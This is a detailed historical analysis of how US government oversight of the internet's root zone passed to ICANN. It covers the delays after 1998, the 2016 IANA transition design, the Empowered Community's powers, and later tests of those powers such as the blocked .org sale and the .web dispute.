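These accounts can be reconciled, since testing whether IANA could run the root also tested whether anyone would stop it. Postel told the Los Angeles Times that he had not thought to ask officials this time because IANA had never asked them about anything before. The episode showed that many operators would follow Postel's instructions and that he would follow the government's, although no statute gave Postel or the government authority over the root.

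### The promise of June 1998

In its first proposal, the Green Paper, NTIA planned to end American oversight "in no event later than September 30, 2000". It received more than 650 comments, many asking for a faster timetable. In its final policy, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper, NTIA hoped to finish before 2000. But it now called 30 September 2000 an "outside" date only if the new corporation was "established and operationally stable". It did not explain how anyone would judge whether the condition had been met, and the paper had no legal force.

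NTIA chose a private non-profit because it expected a private body to adapt faster than a government and to give the growing number of internet users outside the United States a voice. It ruled out management by national governments or by intergovernmental organisations, which only a few commenters had wanted. The new body would have directors from around the world but be based in the United States, where the existing staff and expertise were. Some commenters saw the choice of an American headquarters as an attempt to impose American law on the whole internet.

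Five groups submitted designs. Postel sent in a draft for what became ICANN on 2 October 1998 and died two weeks later, after heart surgery. The Commerce Department asked for changes and recognised ICANN on 25 November. In an interview in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, an internet policy scholar who had wanted users to elect ICANN's directors, recalls that Postel assembled the first board "somewhat secretly", which led many people to ask how anyone would hold it to account. The department agreed with the critics and told ICANN to create a voting membership.

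### How the date slipped

Three sets of agreements tied ICANN to the government. The first was a memorandum of understanding on the transition, which the department could end with 120 days' notice. The second, the IANA functions contract, let ICANN keep the records, and the government paid nothing for it. The third, between the department and Network Solutions, required the department's approval for every change to the root zone. The department renewed the first two repeatedly and kept its approval power throughout.

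| Date | What the government did | Next end date |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Signed the memorandum with ICANN | September 2000 |
| 2000 and 2001 | Extended the memorandum twice | September 2002 |
| 2000 to 2006 | Issued a series of IANA functions contracts | Various |
| 2002 and 2003 | Extended the memorandum twice more | September 2006 |
| June 2005 | Stated that it would keep approving changes to the root | None |
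| September 2006 | Renamed the memorandum the Joint Project Agreement | September 2009 |
| September 2009 | Replaced it with the Affirmation of Commitments | None |
| July 2012 | Awarded ICANN a new IANA functions contract | September 2015, with options to 2019 |

Unlike the end date in the Panama Canal treaty, these deadlines did not automatically transfer anything. If ICANN's memorandum had lapsed in 2000, the Commerce Department would have kept its power over the root, and ICANN would have lost its official recognition. Each deadline therefore put pressure on ICANN but not on the department.

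### A task without a definition of success

Well before the first deadline, the department had decided to keep its authority over the root. In July 1999 it told Congress that it had "no intention of transferring control over the root system to ICANN at this time". It was willing to discuss letting ICANN operate the master server, but only under American direction.

The department had a reason to be firm that summer. Network Solutions refused to recognise ICANN until ICANN had authority over the root, and claimed that it could run .com, .net and .org without supervision once its government contract ended. The department replied that it could reassign the work to another company, which it could do only if it controlled the root. It kept its position even after Network Solutions reached agreements with ICANN that autumn. The reporter Nick Patience noted that under those agreements the department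 had no plans to transfer its policy authority over the root to anyone.

The department may not even have had the power to transfer this authority. Congress had asked for a legal review, which GAO published as *Department of Commerce* (2000). According to Route Fifty's *ICANN is on the up-and-up, GAO decides* (2000), GAO found the agreements with ICANN lawful but doubted whether the department could give away control of the root, because no statute had granted it that control. The department called the question moot.

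The memorandum did list tasks for ICANN, but the department alone would decide when ICANN had done enough. The department had to publish only one report, at the end of the project, and by June 2002 it had published no written assessment for three years. Officials told GAO that they didn't want other countries to think the United States was directing ICANN. This defence is odd, because without published criteria ICANN depended more on the department's private opinion.

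### Was ICANN ready?

In his history of the transition, Mueller attributes part of the delay to ICANN's early instability and poor accountability (summarised in the Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, 2025). The record up to 2002 supports him. ICANN did introduce competition. More than 180 companies could sell domain names by early 2001, and the price had fallen from $50 a year to $10 or less. But ICANN had signed agreements with only two of roughly 240 country domains and none of the root server operators or regional address registries. It had also promised an independent review of its decisions but could not find qualified people to set one up.

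Elections caused the worst trouble. In 1999 the department had told ICANN that electing its board was the top priority. About 34,000 internet users voted in October 2000, but for five seats instead of the nine ICANN had originally planned. Several winners were critics of ICANN, and Mueller recalls that the other directors isolated them. In February 2002 ICANN's president warned that without reform the experiment would come to "a grinding halt". He proposed giving governments seats on the board and ending the elections, and ICANN did end the elections.

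A cautious government might well have extended the memorandum in these years, but the department's use of the extra time is harder to defend. In August 2000, two months before anyone had voted, it removed the tasks concerning elected directors from the memorandum, explaining that ICANN already had a process for completing them. Dropping this requirement was strange if the department was keeping control mainly because it distrusted ICANN.

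Distrust also explains the later delay poorly. In 2009 the department let the Joint Project Agreement expire and gave up its power to dismiss ICANN as its partner in the transition. The agreement's replacement, the Affirmation of Commitments, set up periodic reviews of ICANN's performance and let either side withdraw at any time. By then the government evidently trusted ICANN enough to stop supervising its policies, but it still insisted on approving every change to the root, the more mechanical part of the work.

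### The United Nations summit and the fear of other governments

American control of the root became a diplomatic dispute at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many governments asked why one country should supervise a system they all used, and several wanted an intergovernmental body to take over.

On 30 June 2005, shortly before a UN working group published its proposals, NTIA announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root, and set no end date. CircleID's *The US Department of Commerce, the DNS Root, and ICANN* interpreted the statement as more of a threat to ICANN than a grab for power. The timing suggests that the statement was also a message to the summit. That September the European Union, which Washington had counted as an ally, proposed giving governments a larger role.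 In November the US House of Representatives voted 423 to 0 for keeping American oversight. The summit left the existing arrangement in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses policy but cannot decide it.

Fear of a takeover explains well why the United States took a hard line in 2005, but not why it missed its deadline in 2000. In 1998 only a few commenters had suggested UN management. The dispute grew partly because the United States was still in charge years after it had promised to leave, so the delay helped create the danger that officials then cited as a reason for more delay.

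### What the leverage was worth

The dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for adult websites, shows how the United States could influence ICANN without refusing a change to the root. In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with ICM Registry, the company that wanted to run the domain. The Commerce Department received thousands of protests, many from conservative religious groups, and in August it asked ICANN to delay. So did the chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN. The board rejected the application in 2006 and again in 2007.

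The American letter may not have decided the matter, because other governments also disliked .xxx. But it arrived between the June statement and the Tunis meeting, and it gave critics an example of the political interference they had warned about. ICM Registry took its case to an independent review panel and won in 2010. ICANN approved the domain in March 2011, and NTIA, which disagreed with the decision, let the domain into the root the following month. A refusal would have confirmed foreign complaints about American control. NTIA's veto was thus most useful when NTIA didn't have to exercise it, and by 2011 NTIA could hardly use it against a controversial domain.

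The IANA functions contract gave Washington a more practical form of leverage. In November 2011 NTIA invited bids for the next contract, while many people were complaining about conflicts of interest on ICANN's board. In March 2012 it cancelled the competition because no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements. ICANN tried again and won the contract in July. Under the new terms, the staff who kept the records could not "initiate, advance, or advocate" policy about them. NTIA could impose this improvement because ICANN had to keep reapplying for the work.

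This leverage was also easy to keep. The contract cost the government nothing, and NTIA described its own part as clerical. Countries that objected could build a rival root, which would have split the internet, or try to win a vote at the United Nations, which could not force American contractors to comply. Unlike the Panama Canal, the root needed no soldiers to guard it, and for most of the 2000s Washington faced little more than repeated criticism at conferences for keeping it.

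The best explanation for the delays in the middle years is that missing the deadline carried no penalty. ICANN's failings justified the first extensions, and the summit hardened American policy in 2005, but both would have mattered less if there had been one. The White Paper was vague enough that officials could miss the deadline without formally breaking a promise.

### What had changed by March 2014

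US control of the root started to become harder to defend in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise a treaty on international telecommunications. The year before, a forum of India, Brazil and South Africa had discussed a new UN body to oversee the internet's technical organisations. In Dubai, many countries pressed for binding intergovernmental rules, and 55 countries refused to sign the resulting treaty. The United States argued at the meeting that no government should run the internet, while its Commerce Department approved every change to the root. Congress had made the contradiction more obvious that year with a resolution in favour of a "global Internet free from government control".

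In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, that revealed American surveillance of internet traffic worldwide. *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*, Drazek's account from inside Verisign, notes that this surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN. That hardly mattered politically, because many countries no longer trusted the United States as the internet's guardian, as it had asked them to.

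On 7 October the leaders of ICANN, the five regional address registries and the main technical standards bodies met in Uruguay and issued the Montevideo Statement. They warned that surveillance was undermining trust in the internet and called for faster globalization of ICANN and the IANA functions. American officials found such demands harder to dismiss than when they came from Russia or China, because these signatories ran the system that Washington said it was protecting and generally shared its opposition to UN control. Brazil then called an international conference on internet governance for April 2014.

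NTIA announced on 14 March, a few weeks before that conference, that it would give up its role once ICANN had organised an acceptable plan, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took over that role.

NTIA later presented the transfer as the routine end of a long plan, but the history only partly supports this. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) calls the transfer the "final step" of the 1998 policy, describes the agency's own role as "largely clerical", and says that ICANN had matured enough to do without it. NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) adds that three administrations had supported the commitment. The aim was old, and the release of 2009 was a real step towards it. But the second of those administrations, George W. Bush's, declared in 2005 that the United States would keep its role. ICANN's maturity is not a convincing reason either, since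 the government insisted on an overhaul of ICANN's accountability before it would give up that role. Drazek recalls that the announcement largely surprised the people who worked with ICANN, which suggests that they had not been expecting it as the last step of a plan.

NTIA also concedes much of the opposing case in its account. It says the American role had long irritated foreign governments, and that calls for an intergovernmental takeover would "only grow louder" if the United States stayed. Fear of such a takeover, which had justified keeping control in 2005, had become an argument for giving it up.

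Mueller believes that the Dubai conference persuaded the Obama administration to carry out the old promise, and that Snowden's disclosures then added pressure. His account fits the dates, but we cannot tell from the public record when officials privately decided. He had also spent years arguing for an independent ICANN, though that gives him no obvious reason to rank Dubai above Snowden. The contract did not force a decision in 2014, because it had eighteen months left to run and NTIA could have used its options to keep its role until 2019. NTIA had signed it in July 2012, five months before Dubai, without announcing any plan to give up that role.

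## Internet naming: how the 2016 transfer was designed and carried out

When NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role, it had no plan for a replacement and asked ICANN to convene "global stakeholders" to write one. NTIA ruled out any takeover by governments. It also required that the plan have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of the customers of the IANA functions, and keep the internet open.

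Among NTIA's conditions, only the ban on governments was precise. Supporters of almost any proposal could claim it would keep the internet open, but a proposal to put a committee of states in charge would clearly violate the ban. NTIA cited Congress's 2012 stand against government control, and it had little room to soften the ban. ICANN (2014) collected congressional reactions that month, including one insisting that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government. The head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that several governments wanted to put in charge, welcomed the announcement anyway.

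### Why the recipients wrote the plan

NTIA said it turned to ICANN because ICANN already kept the records and coordinated the system worldwide. It probably had a political reason too, since foreign governments could have called a plan written by American officials one more decision that Washington had made for everybody. NTIA lost little by leaving the drafting to others, because it could reject the result and keep its contract.

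But ICANN had a conflict of interest, because it was organising talks about who should supervise it after the American government stopped. In CircleID (2014), Milton Mueller warned that ICANN wanted autonomy, as all organisations do, and that other groups would have to keep it in check.

ICANN dealt with this partly by letting others draft the transfer plan. After taking public comments on the process, it set up a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities in June 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. The group was to collect and combine proposals that the communities wrote themselves, which kept ICANN's staff from writing their own terms. But the process brought in few outsiders, and the groups that designed the new powers over ICANN were largely the ones that would hold them.

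### Three plans combined into one

The five regional address registries wrote the plan for numbers such as IP addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, wrote the plan for protocol numbers. Both plans were ready in January 2015. Both groups already made their own policies outside ICANN and used it mainly as a record-keeper, so they could manage without NTIA fairly easily. The registries proposed a contract with ICANN that set service levels, and a committee with members from each region to review ICANN's performance. The IETF kept its existing agreements.

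Domain names were harder. A working group with 19 members and 115 other participants missed its January deadline, largely because ICANN both made policy for names and kept the records. If NTIA's contract simply ended, ICANN would supervise itself. Some participants wanted a new outside organisation to hold the contract, while others wanted to leave the work with ICANN and strengthen the controls on ICANN. An outside organisation could have taken the work away from ICANN, but it would have needed its own money, staff and supervisor.

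The group compromised by creating a non-profit affiliate of ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to do the work. ICANN replaced NTIA as the customer, and PTI replaced ICANN as the contractor. PTI is a separate legal entity but hardly independent, since ICANN is its only member and elects its directors, according to ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023). The separation is still useful because PTI has its own budget and a written contract, so outsiders can see what the work costs and whether PTI does it properly, and could detach the whole operation if necessary.

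A Customer Standing Committee monitors the service. Its core members are two representatives of generic domains such as .com, two of country domains, and a liaison from PTI. It can take an unresolved problem to the councils that make policy for generic and country domains, but it cannot give PTI orders or start a formal inquiry. A separate team must review PTI's work at least every five years.

Each community can move its work to another operator, but some can do so much more easily than others. The address registries can end their contract with ICANN, and the IETF can end its agreement on six months' notice. The names community needs a special review, a further working group, large majorities in both policy councils and the approval of ICANN's board. If the board refuses, the community can make it reconsider. The names community therefore has the weakest threat to leave, even though ICANN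 has the most power over names. ICANN transferred the IANA trademarks and web addresses to a trust linked to the IETF so that a new operator could use them, which made leaving more practical for all three communities.

Nobody took over NTIA's job of approving changes to the root zone. PTI would send each change straight to Verisign. The two sides ran a parallel system for 90 days, ending in July 2016, to check that the root zone file came out correctly without NTIA. NTIA described the removal of its approval as the only technical change in operations.

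### Why the transfer had to wait for accountability reforms

NTIA's contract covered record-keeping, but the 2012 competition had shown that NTIA could also use it to put pressure on ICANN. The Congressional Research Service reports that many people saw the American role as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job or fell under the control of a single interest. A second working group therefore designed a replacement for NTIA's pressure, and NTIA required both groups' plans before it would give up its role.

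The order mattered because ICANN's directors would have had little reason to accept new limits after the contract ended. While NTIA could still refuse the transfer, directors who wanted it had to accept a body that could dismiss them.

An early draft from the working group would have made the community ICANN's sole "member", a status that carries wide rights under California law. The board objected, and the group settled for "sole designator", whose main legal right is to appoint and remove directors. The group then wrote the other powers it wanted into ICANN's bylaws. It also postponed some difficult subjects, including human rights and which country's law should govern ICANN, until after the transfer.

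ICANN's board accepted both plans on 10 March 2016 and adopted new bylaws on 27 May. NTIA approved the plans on 9 June.

### The Empowered Community

The new body, the Empowered Community, has five members, all groups within ICANN: the address registries' organisation, the organisations for country domains and for generic domains, the At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual users, and the Governmental Advisory Committee. It is a California association with no staff, property or directors, and its registered address is ICANN's office. It exists only to use the powers the bylaws give it.

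| Power | Groups in favour | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws, or a sale of ICANN's assets | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |
| Take ICANN to independent review | 3 | 1 |

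A group that does not reply counts as abstaining. A budget stands unless four groups act against it, so abstentions favour the board. The fundamental bylaws, which include the community's own powers, can change only if three groups approve, so abstentions there protect the community. Two objections are enough to block the use of any power in the table.

These figures come from the bylaws as amended in 2023. The groups considered further changes in June 2026, according to a notice from the Number Resource Organization, which represents the address registries.

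### Removing a director, step by step

ICANN has sixteen voting directors. The Nominating Committee, a panel that recruits candidates, selects eight. The groups in the Empowered Community, except the governments' committee, nominate seven. The last is ICANN's president, whom the community cannot remove.

Suppose that an internet user wants to remove one of the Nominating Committee's eight, and petitions the At-Large Advisory Committee on 1 March.

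1. The committee has 21 days, until 22 March, to accept or reject the petition. It must first invite the director and the board's chair to discuss the complaint with the petitioner.
2. If it accepts, it has seven more days, until 29 March, to find a second group that supports the petition. The organisation for country domains agrees. Without a second supporter the process would end here, as BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports of a later petition against a bylaw change.
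3. ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days, by 19 April. Anyone interested can take part, and the director should attend.
4. The five groups have another 21 days, until 10 May, to decide.

The director loses the seat by three to one if At-Large and the organisations for country and generic domains vote for removal, the address registries object and the governments abstain. If the governments object instead of abstaining, the director stays and cannot face the same process again during that term. The procedure takes up to 70 days, or longer if the petitioners ask to hold the forum at ICANN's next public meeting.

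Before taking office, each director except the president signs a letter accepting removal for any reason, so the community doesn't have to prove misconduct. The letter includes a conditional resignation that takes effect when the community gives notice. Getting agreement within each group may be the harder part of removing a director. For example, the generic domains organisation can support a removal only with two-thirds of the votes in both halves of its council, or three-quarters in one half and a majority in the other.

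The rules differ for the seven directors who were each nominated by a single group. Only that group can remove its director, by a three-quarters majority, after a forum and a week of public comment. This fits badly with another bylaw, which requires directors to serve ICANN as a whole and not the group that chose them. The group could remove a director for voting against its wishes, even if the director did so for the general good.

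Recalling the entire board is harder from the start, because the first group needs two supporters in the seven days instead of one.

### The independent review process

The Empowered Community can replace directors, but a company or user with a complaint about one decision needs a quicker remedy. Under the independent review process, anyone ICANN has harmed by breaking its bylaws can take the complaint to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. They should come from a standing panel of at least seven experts, whom ICANN's groups nominate and its board confirms. The three arbitrators examine the facts anew and should rule within six months.

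The main reform made the rulings binding. When ICM Registry won its case over the .xxx domain in 2010, the panel treated its findings as advice to the board. Under the new bylaws, ICANN agrees in advance to obey the rulings, and a winner can ask a court to enforce them. The Empowered Community can also bring cases, at ICANN's expense.

The process does not cover address numbers, protocol numbers or decisions about who runs a country's domain. Panels cannot overrule a board decision that falls within reasonable business judgement. ICANN pays for the arbitrators and administration, but other claimants normally pay their own lawyers, which few individual users could afford. The process is therefore likely to serve companies with valuable domains better than it serves the public.

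### Too much power for governments, or too little?

American critics feared that foreign governments, especially ones that censor the internet, would gain control of ICANN once the US government stopped supervising it. Some governments thought the transfer plan sidelined them. Both complaints concerned ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

The committee gained a vote in the Empowered Community, but under a restriction called the "carve-out", it may not vote on whether to challenge something the board did on the committee's advice. In those cases, powers that normally need the support of four groups need only three. Several governments, including those of Brazil and France, objected that no other group faced a similar restriction. The carve-out's defenders could reply that no other group's advice had the same weight, since the board must try to negotiate a solution before it rejects the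 governments' agreed advice. The plan also kept government officials off the board.

The critics in Washington focused on the number of directors needed to reject that advice, which rose from a majority of the board to 60 per cent. With all sixteen directors voting, that means ten votes instead of nine. The higher threshold applies only to advice that no government has formally opposed, so, as NTIA pointed out, the United States could remove this protection from any advice by objecting to it.

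Critics also worried about censorship. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2016), the version written for the transfer, forbid ICANN from regulating the content of websites that use domain names.

A more cautious group accepted the plan but wanted a trial first. They argued that the United States could not take its role back if the new arrangements failed, and that ICANN had not yet settled the postponed questions. NTIA replied that the community's powers were a last resort that it hoped nobody would ever use, so a trial would reveal little. The designers had instead worked through 37 imagined crises on paper, such as insolvency or a board that ignored its bylaws. NTIA was right that nobody can stage a realistic board recall. But the whole system depends on busy volunteers in five separate groups responding within a week, and a paper exercise cannot show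 whether they will.

### Congress and the court

Congress had been resisting the transfer since 2014. A law passed that December barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role before 30 September 2015, and a second law extended the ban for a year. In August 2015 NTIA extended ICANN's contract to 30 September 2016. The bans probably caused little delay, because the communities could legally keep working on their plans and did not finish them until March 2016.

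In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress 30 legislative days to examine the final plan, but the Senate never passed it. In 2016 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a stronger bill that would have barred NTIA from going ahead with the transfer unless a new law expressly allowed it, and a House committee approved a third spending ban.

The wording of the second ban made it harder to extend. Congress usually keeps the government open with stopgap budgets that carry over the previous year's restrictions. But the second ban included a provision that it would not apply in the fiscal year beginning on 1 October 2016, regardless of any other law. Opponents of the transfer therefore needed Congress to pass a new ban. Cruz pushed for one in the stopgap budget of late September, but Congress left it out.

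Opponents argued that the government was giving away federal property, which under the constitution requires the approval of Congress. NTIA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) denied that the transfer disposed of any government property in violation of the constitution. NTIA had also argued that an agency could stop buying a service it no longer needed. In September 2016 GAO largely agreed with NTIA, although in 2000 it had doubted whether the Commerce Department could transfer control of the root. GAO concluded that the root zone file was probably not government property. The government did have a property right in ICANN's services under the contract, but letting the contract run out would not give that right away.

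In the last days of September, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transfer. They repeated the property argument and claimed that ICANN might interfere with free speech or with the .gov addresses that states use. Judge George Hanks heard them on 30 September and refused, finding that harms that only might happen did not justify an emergency order. The states' examples of past misconduct by ICANN did little to help their case, because all of it had happened under the American supervision they wanted to preserve. The judge did not make a final ruling on the property question, but the contract expired that night.

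### What the United States kept

The government lost its power to approve changes to the root and to give the IANA work to somebody other than ICANN. It kept several other links:

- **American law.** ICANN remains a California corporation with its main office in Los Angeles County, and its board cannot move that office if the community objects. American courts can hear cases against it, and American competition law applies to it.
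- **Government domains.** In letters of June 2016, ICANN agreed not to reassign .gov or .mil without NTIA's written approval. Some critics thought that only a binding contract would be safe.
- **A seat among governments.** The United States stayed on the Governmental Advisory Committee, with the same right as any other member to block a consensus.
- **Root servers.** American agencies kept the ones they already ran.

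The US government also kept its agreement with Verisign, which was worth more commercially than the other links. The two sides removed the part that required NTIA's approval for changes to the root, but the rest stayed in force. The agreement capped the wholesale price of a .com name, then $7.85 a year, and Verisign could not raise the cap without the government's consent. Buyers all over the world paid that price, but no other government had a say in it.

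## Internet naming since 2016: how the new checks have been used

The internet's root has kept working normally since NTIA stopped approving changes to it in October 2016. Every month the Customer Standing Committee reports on Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), the ICANN affiliate that keeps the records. ICANN's *CSC Findings of IANA Naming Function Performance Report* (2025) for June shows that PTI met all 64 of its targets. ICANN recorded one miss in July and another in September, both for technical checks, and the committee accepted PTI's explanations.

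ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Initial Report* (2025), part of the five-yearly review of PTI, similarly found that PTI works reliably and efficiently. Address numbers have a separate review committee, which found only minor problems in 2025, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026). Since 2024, ICANN and Verisign have been replacing the cryptographic key that secures the root zone, work that CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes as largely invisible to the public.

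Good service is weak evidence that the accountability reforms work. ICANN did the same job before 2016, and NTIA never refused a request, so there was little reason to expect service to change. In addition, the targets measure how well PTI handles requests, so they would not reveal a board that was misusing its power over names.

### What the Empowered Community has done

The Empowered Community's five groups first acted together in July 2017, when they unanimously approved a change to ICANN's fundamental bylaws (Bladel, 2017, *Empowered Community Approval Notice for Board Resolution 2017.05.18.04*). The change set up a board committee to handle complaints about ICANN's decisions. BTW Media describes another approval in 2023, and the email index in *Official appointment of the GNSO Representative to the Empowered Community Administration* (Agnew, 2025) lists one from January 2025. The groups'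 letters, published by ICANN, record the events of 2026.

| Date | Proposal or request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Create a board committee for complaints | Approved by all five groups |
| December 2019 | Let the address registries inspect records about the sale of .org | Refused by ICANN |
| 2023 | Change the rules for reviewing PTI and separating it from ICANN | Approved |
| January 2025 | Change the fundamental bylaws | Approved |
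| June 2025 | Challenge the delay of an accountability review | No support from other groups, one objection |
| June 2026 | Reject a bylaw that keeps reviews suspended | No support from other groups |
| July 2026 | Change the rules for PTI's reviews and the Customer Standing Committee | Approved by four groups, with governments abstaining |

The groups also formally appoint directors. In 2026 they filled six seats, each with the person the nominating body had chosen. There is no record of them removing a director, recalling the board or rejecting a budget. Usually nobody starts the process. The Empowered Community Administration (2023), which handles the groups' paperwork, certified that no one had petitioned against that year's changes to the Nominating Committee. The Empowered Community Administration (2025) certified the same for ICANN's five-year strategic plan, and nobody challenged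 the budgets of 2026.

### The overdue accountability reviews

Both failed petitions came from the At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual users, and both concerned ICANN's failure to hold a review on schedule. The bylaws require a community team to review ICANN's accountability and transparency every five years. The fourth review was already late when the board delayed it indefinitely in May 2025, Domain Incite reported.

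At-Large asked the other groups to join a formal request that the board reconsider, but none did. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, called the request the first attempt by any group to use the community's powers against ICANN. The country domains' organisation objected because it thought ICANN was stuck in a cycle of constant, increasingly burdensome reviews, and it wanted to examine the whole system before starting another one. Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, replied in a comment on Murphy's article that the fourth review could have examined the system itself. She thought the real aim was to avoid a review that nobody outside it could control.

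In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change setting rules for the continued suspension of the mandatory reviews. At-Large had objected during the public consultation, and its chair complained in a petition to reject the change that the board had ignored many of its recommendations (Zuck, 2026). No other group supported the petition within the seven days allowed (Wheeler, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, 2026). The address registries had consulted their members around the world and received no comments in favour of the petition, according to ASO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026).

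A working group is now designing a replacement system. Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren* reports that the group's second draft proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's whole structure every fifteen. Comments close on 22 December 2026, and the final report is due by March 2027. The draft timetable starts in 2028, roughly four years after the postponed review should have begun. The board stopped following a rule about its own accountability a year before changing it, and the groups that could have objected let it do so. The new system may still be better, and the complaint about too many reviews came from volunteers who have to carry them out.

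One possible reason the groups rarely use their powers is that directors avoid provoking them, and there is some evidence for this. While planning for new domains, the board decided that it could not enforce certain promises about website content without amending the bylaws, which forbid ICANN from policing content. Three groups would have had to approve the amendment. Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* reported that only At-Large was in favour and that the board was unlikely to win over the other two.

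The petitions of 2025 and 2026 support the other explanation, that the threshold is too high. Abstentions count in the board's favour on budgets and ordinary bylaws, so for most of its business the board can rely on the groups being busy or divided. It has to win their support only to change the fundamental bylaws. Another obstacle in 2025 was that the country domains' organisation had considered the At-Large proposal and disagreed with it, so a lower threshold would have let one group speak for everyone.

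### The sale of .org

The hardest test of the new arrangements began in November 2019. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet, agreed to sell the company that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The company, Public Interest Registry, was also a non-profit. Charities and campaign groups around the world used .org, which had more than 10.5 million addresses.

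Despite thousands of objections, ICANN had renewed the registry's contract in June 2019 without the clause that limited price rises to 10 per cent a year. A private owner could raise prices much faster, and an established charity cannot easily change the address its supporters know. iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* describes a "firestorm" of protest from domain owners and well-known internet figures, and notes that former ICANN executives and industry veterans ran Ethos. The Internet Society argued that the sale would give it a permanent endowment.

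At first ICANN said it "does not have the authority" to intervene, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*, which dates the statement to December. On 31 December the address registries asked to see ICANN's records on the sale, saying they wanted to know whether they might need to use their community powers. ICANN's general counsel refused, saying such requests could cover only accounts and board minutes. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* pointed out that ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy, which anyone can use, was in some ways broader than the special right of the groups that supervise ICANN.

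The Empowered Community could not block the sale directly. It could have asked the board to reconsider a decision or taken ICANN to independent review, but either step would have needed several weeks and the support of three groups. Removing directors would also have been slow and would not by itself have stopped the sale.

ICANN did have its own power to refuse the change of control, under its contract with the registry. In *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*, Sullivan (2020), who led the Internet Society, acknowledged that the change required ICANN's consent. ICANN asked the parties for more information three times, received more than 30 letters and held a public forum. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse. The board listed his office's views among those it had considered (ICANN).

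The board refused on 30 April, as ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records. Its main reason was that .org would pass from an organisation with a public purpose to one that had to serve investors. The registry also needed approval in Pennsylvania, where it was incorporated, to stop being a non-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the state's review would not finish before ICANN's deadline of 4 May. The board left the parties free to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved the conversion. They abandoned the sale instead, and the company promised in Public Interest Registry's *Continued Stability for .ORG* not to contest the decision.

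Legally, the consent clause in the contract stopped the sale, but ICANN's reason for using it is less clear. Five months of protest had not led the board to refuse the sale, but it did so about two weeks after Becerra's letter. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN may have compared the risk of fighting Ethos in court with the risk of fighting Becerra. As California's attorney general, Becerra supervised the state's non-profits, including ICANN. No official in another country had similar authority over it. If his letter was decisive, the most effective check on ICANN since 2016 came from the American legal ties that the transfer had left in place, rather than from the powers created to replace NTIA.

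Ethos complained that the refusal set "a dangerous precedent" by letting outside pressure decide who could buy a registry. It had a point about predictability, since ICANN first disclaimed authority and then blocked a billion-dollar sale within five months. But the contract had always required ICANN's consent, and Ethos chose not to challenge the refusal.

Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, took ICANN to independent review over the removal of the price caps. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules in how it removed them. The panel did not restore the caps, and they have not come back.

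### Ten years to settle .web

The best-known independent review concerned .web, a possible rival to .com. Seven companies had applied to run it in 2012. In July 2016 Nu Dot Co won it at an ICANN auction for $135 million. The money came from Verisign, the operator of .com, which had not applied for .web but had arranged to take it over afterwards. Losing applicants were angry that this arrangement had been kept secret. They also missed out on a share of the proceeds, which went to ICANN but would have been split among the losers in a private auction.

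Afilias, the runner-up, brought a case in 2018. The bylaws set a target of six months, but this case took two and a half years. ICANN's *WEB Independent Review Process Update* (2021) announced the ruling of 20 May 2021. Both sides declared victory, with Afilias stressing that ICANN had broken its bylaws by treating Afilias unfairly, and Verisign that the panel had refused to give Afilias the domain. According to ICANNWiki, the panel found that ICANN had acted against its bylaws but rejected most of the remedies Afilias wanted, including disqualifying Nu Dot Co's bid. ICANN should have decided whether the arrangement with Verisign was allowed before it began contracting with Nu Dot Co, and the panel left that decision to ICANN.

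ICANN was slow to comply with the ruling. The ruling became final at the end of 2021, and Domain Incite reported that ICANN took another 16 months to decide that Nu Dot Co could keep its winning bid. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, brought a second case, which ICANN (2023) contested. Altanovo apparently withdrew that case in 2026, and Domain Incite suspected that Verisign had paid it to do so. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported that Verisign announced in July 2026, ten years after the auction, that it controlled .web.

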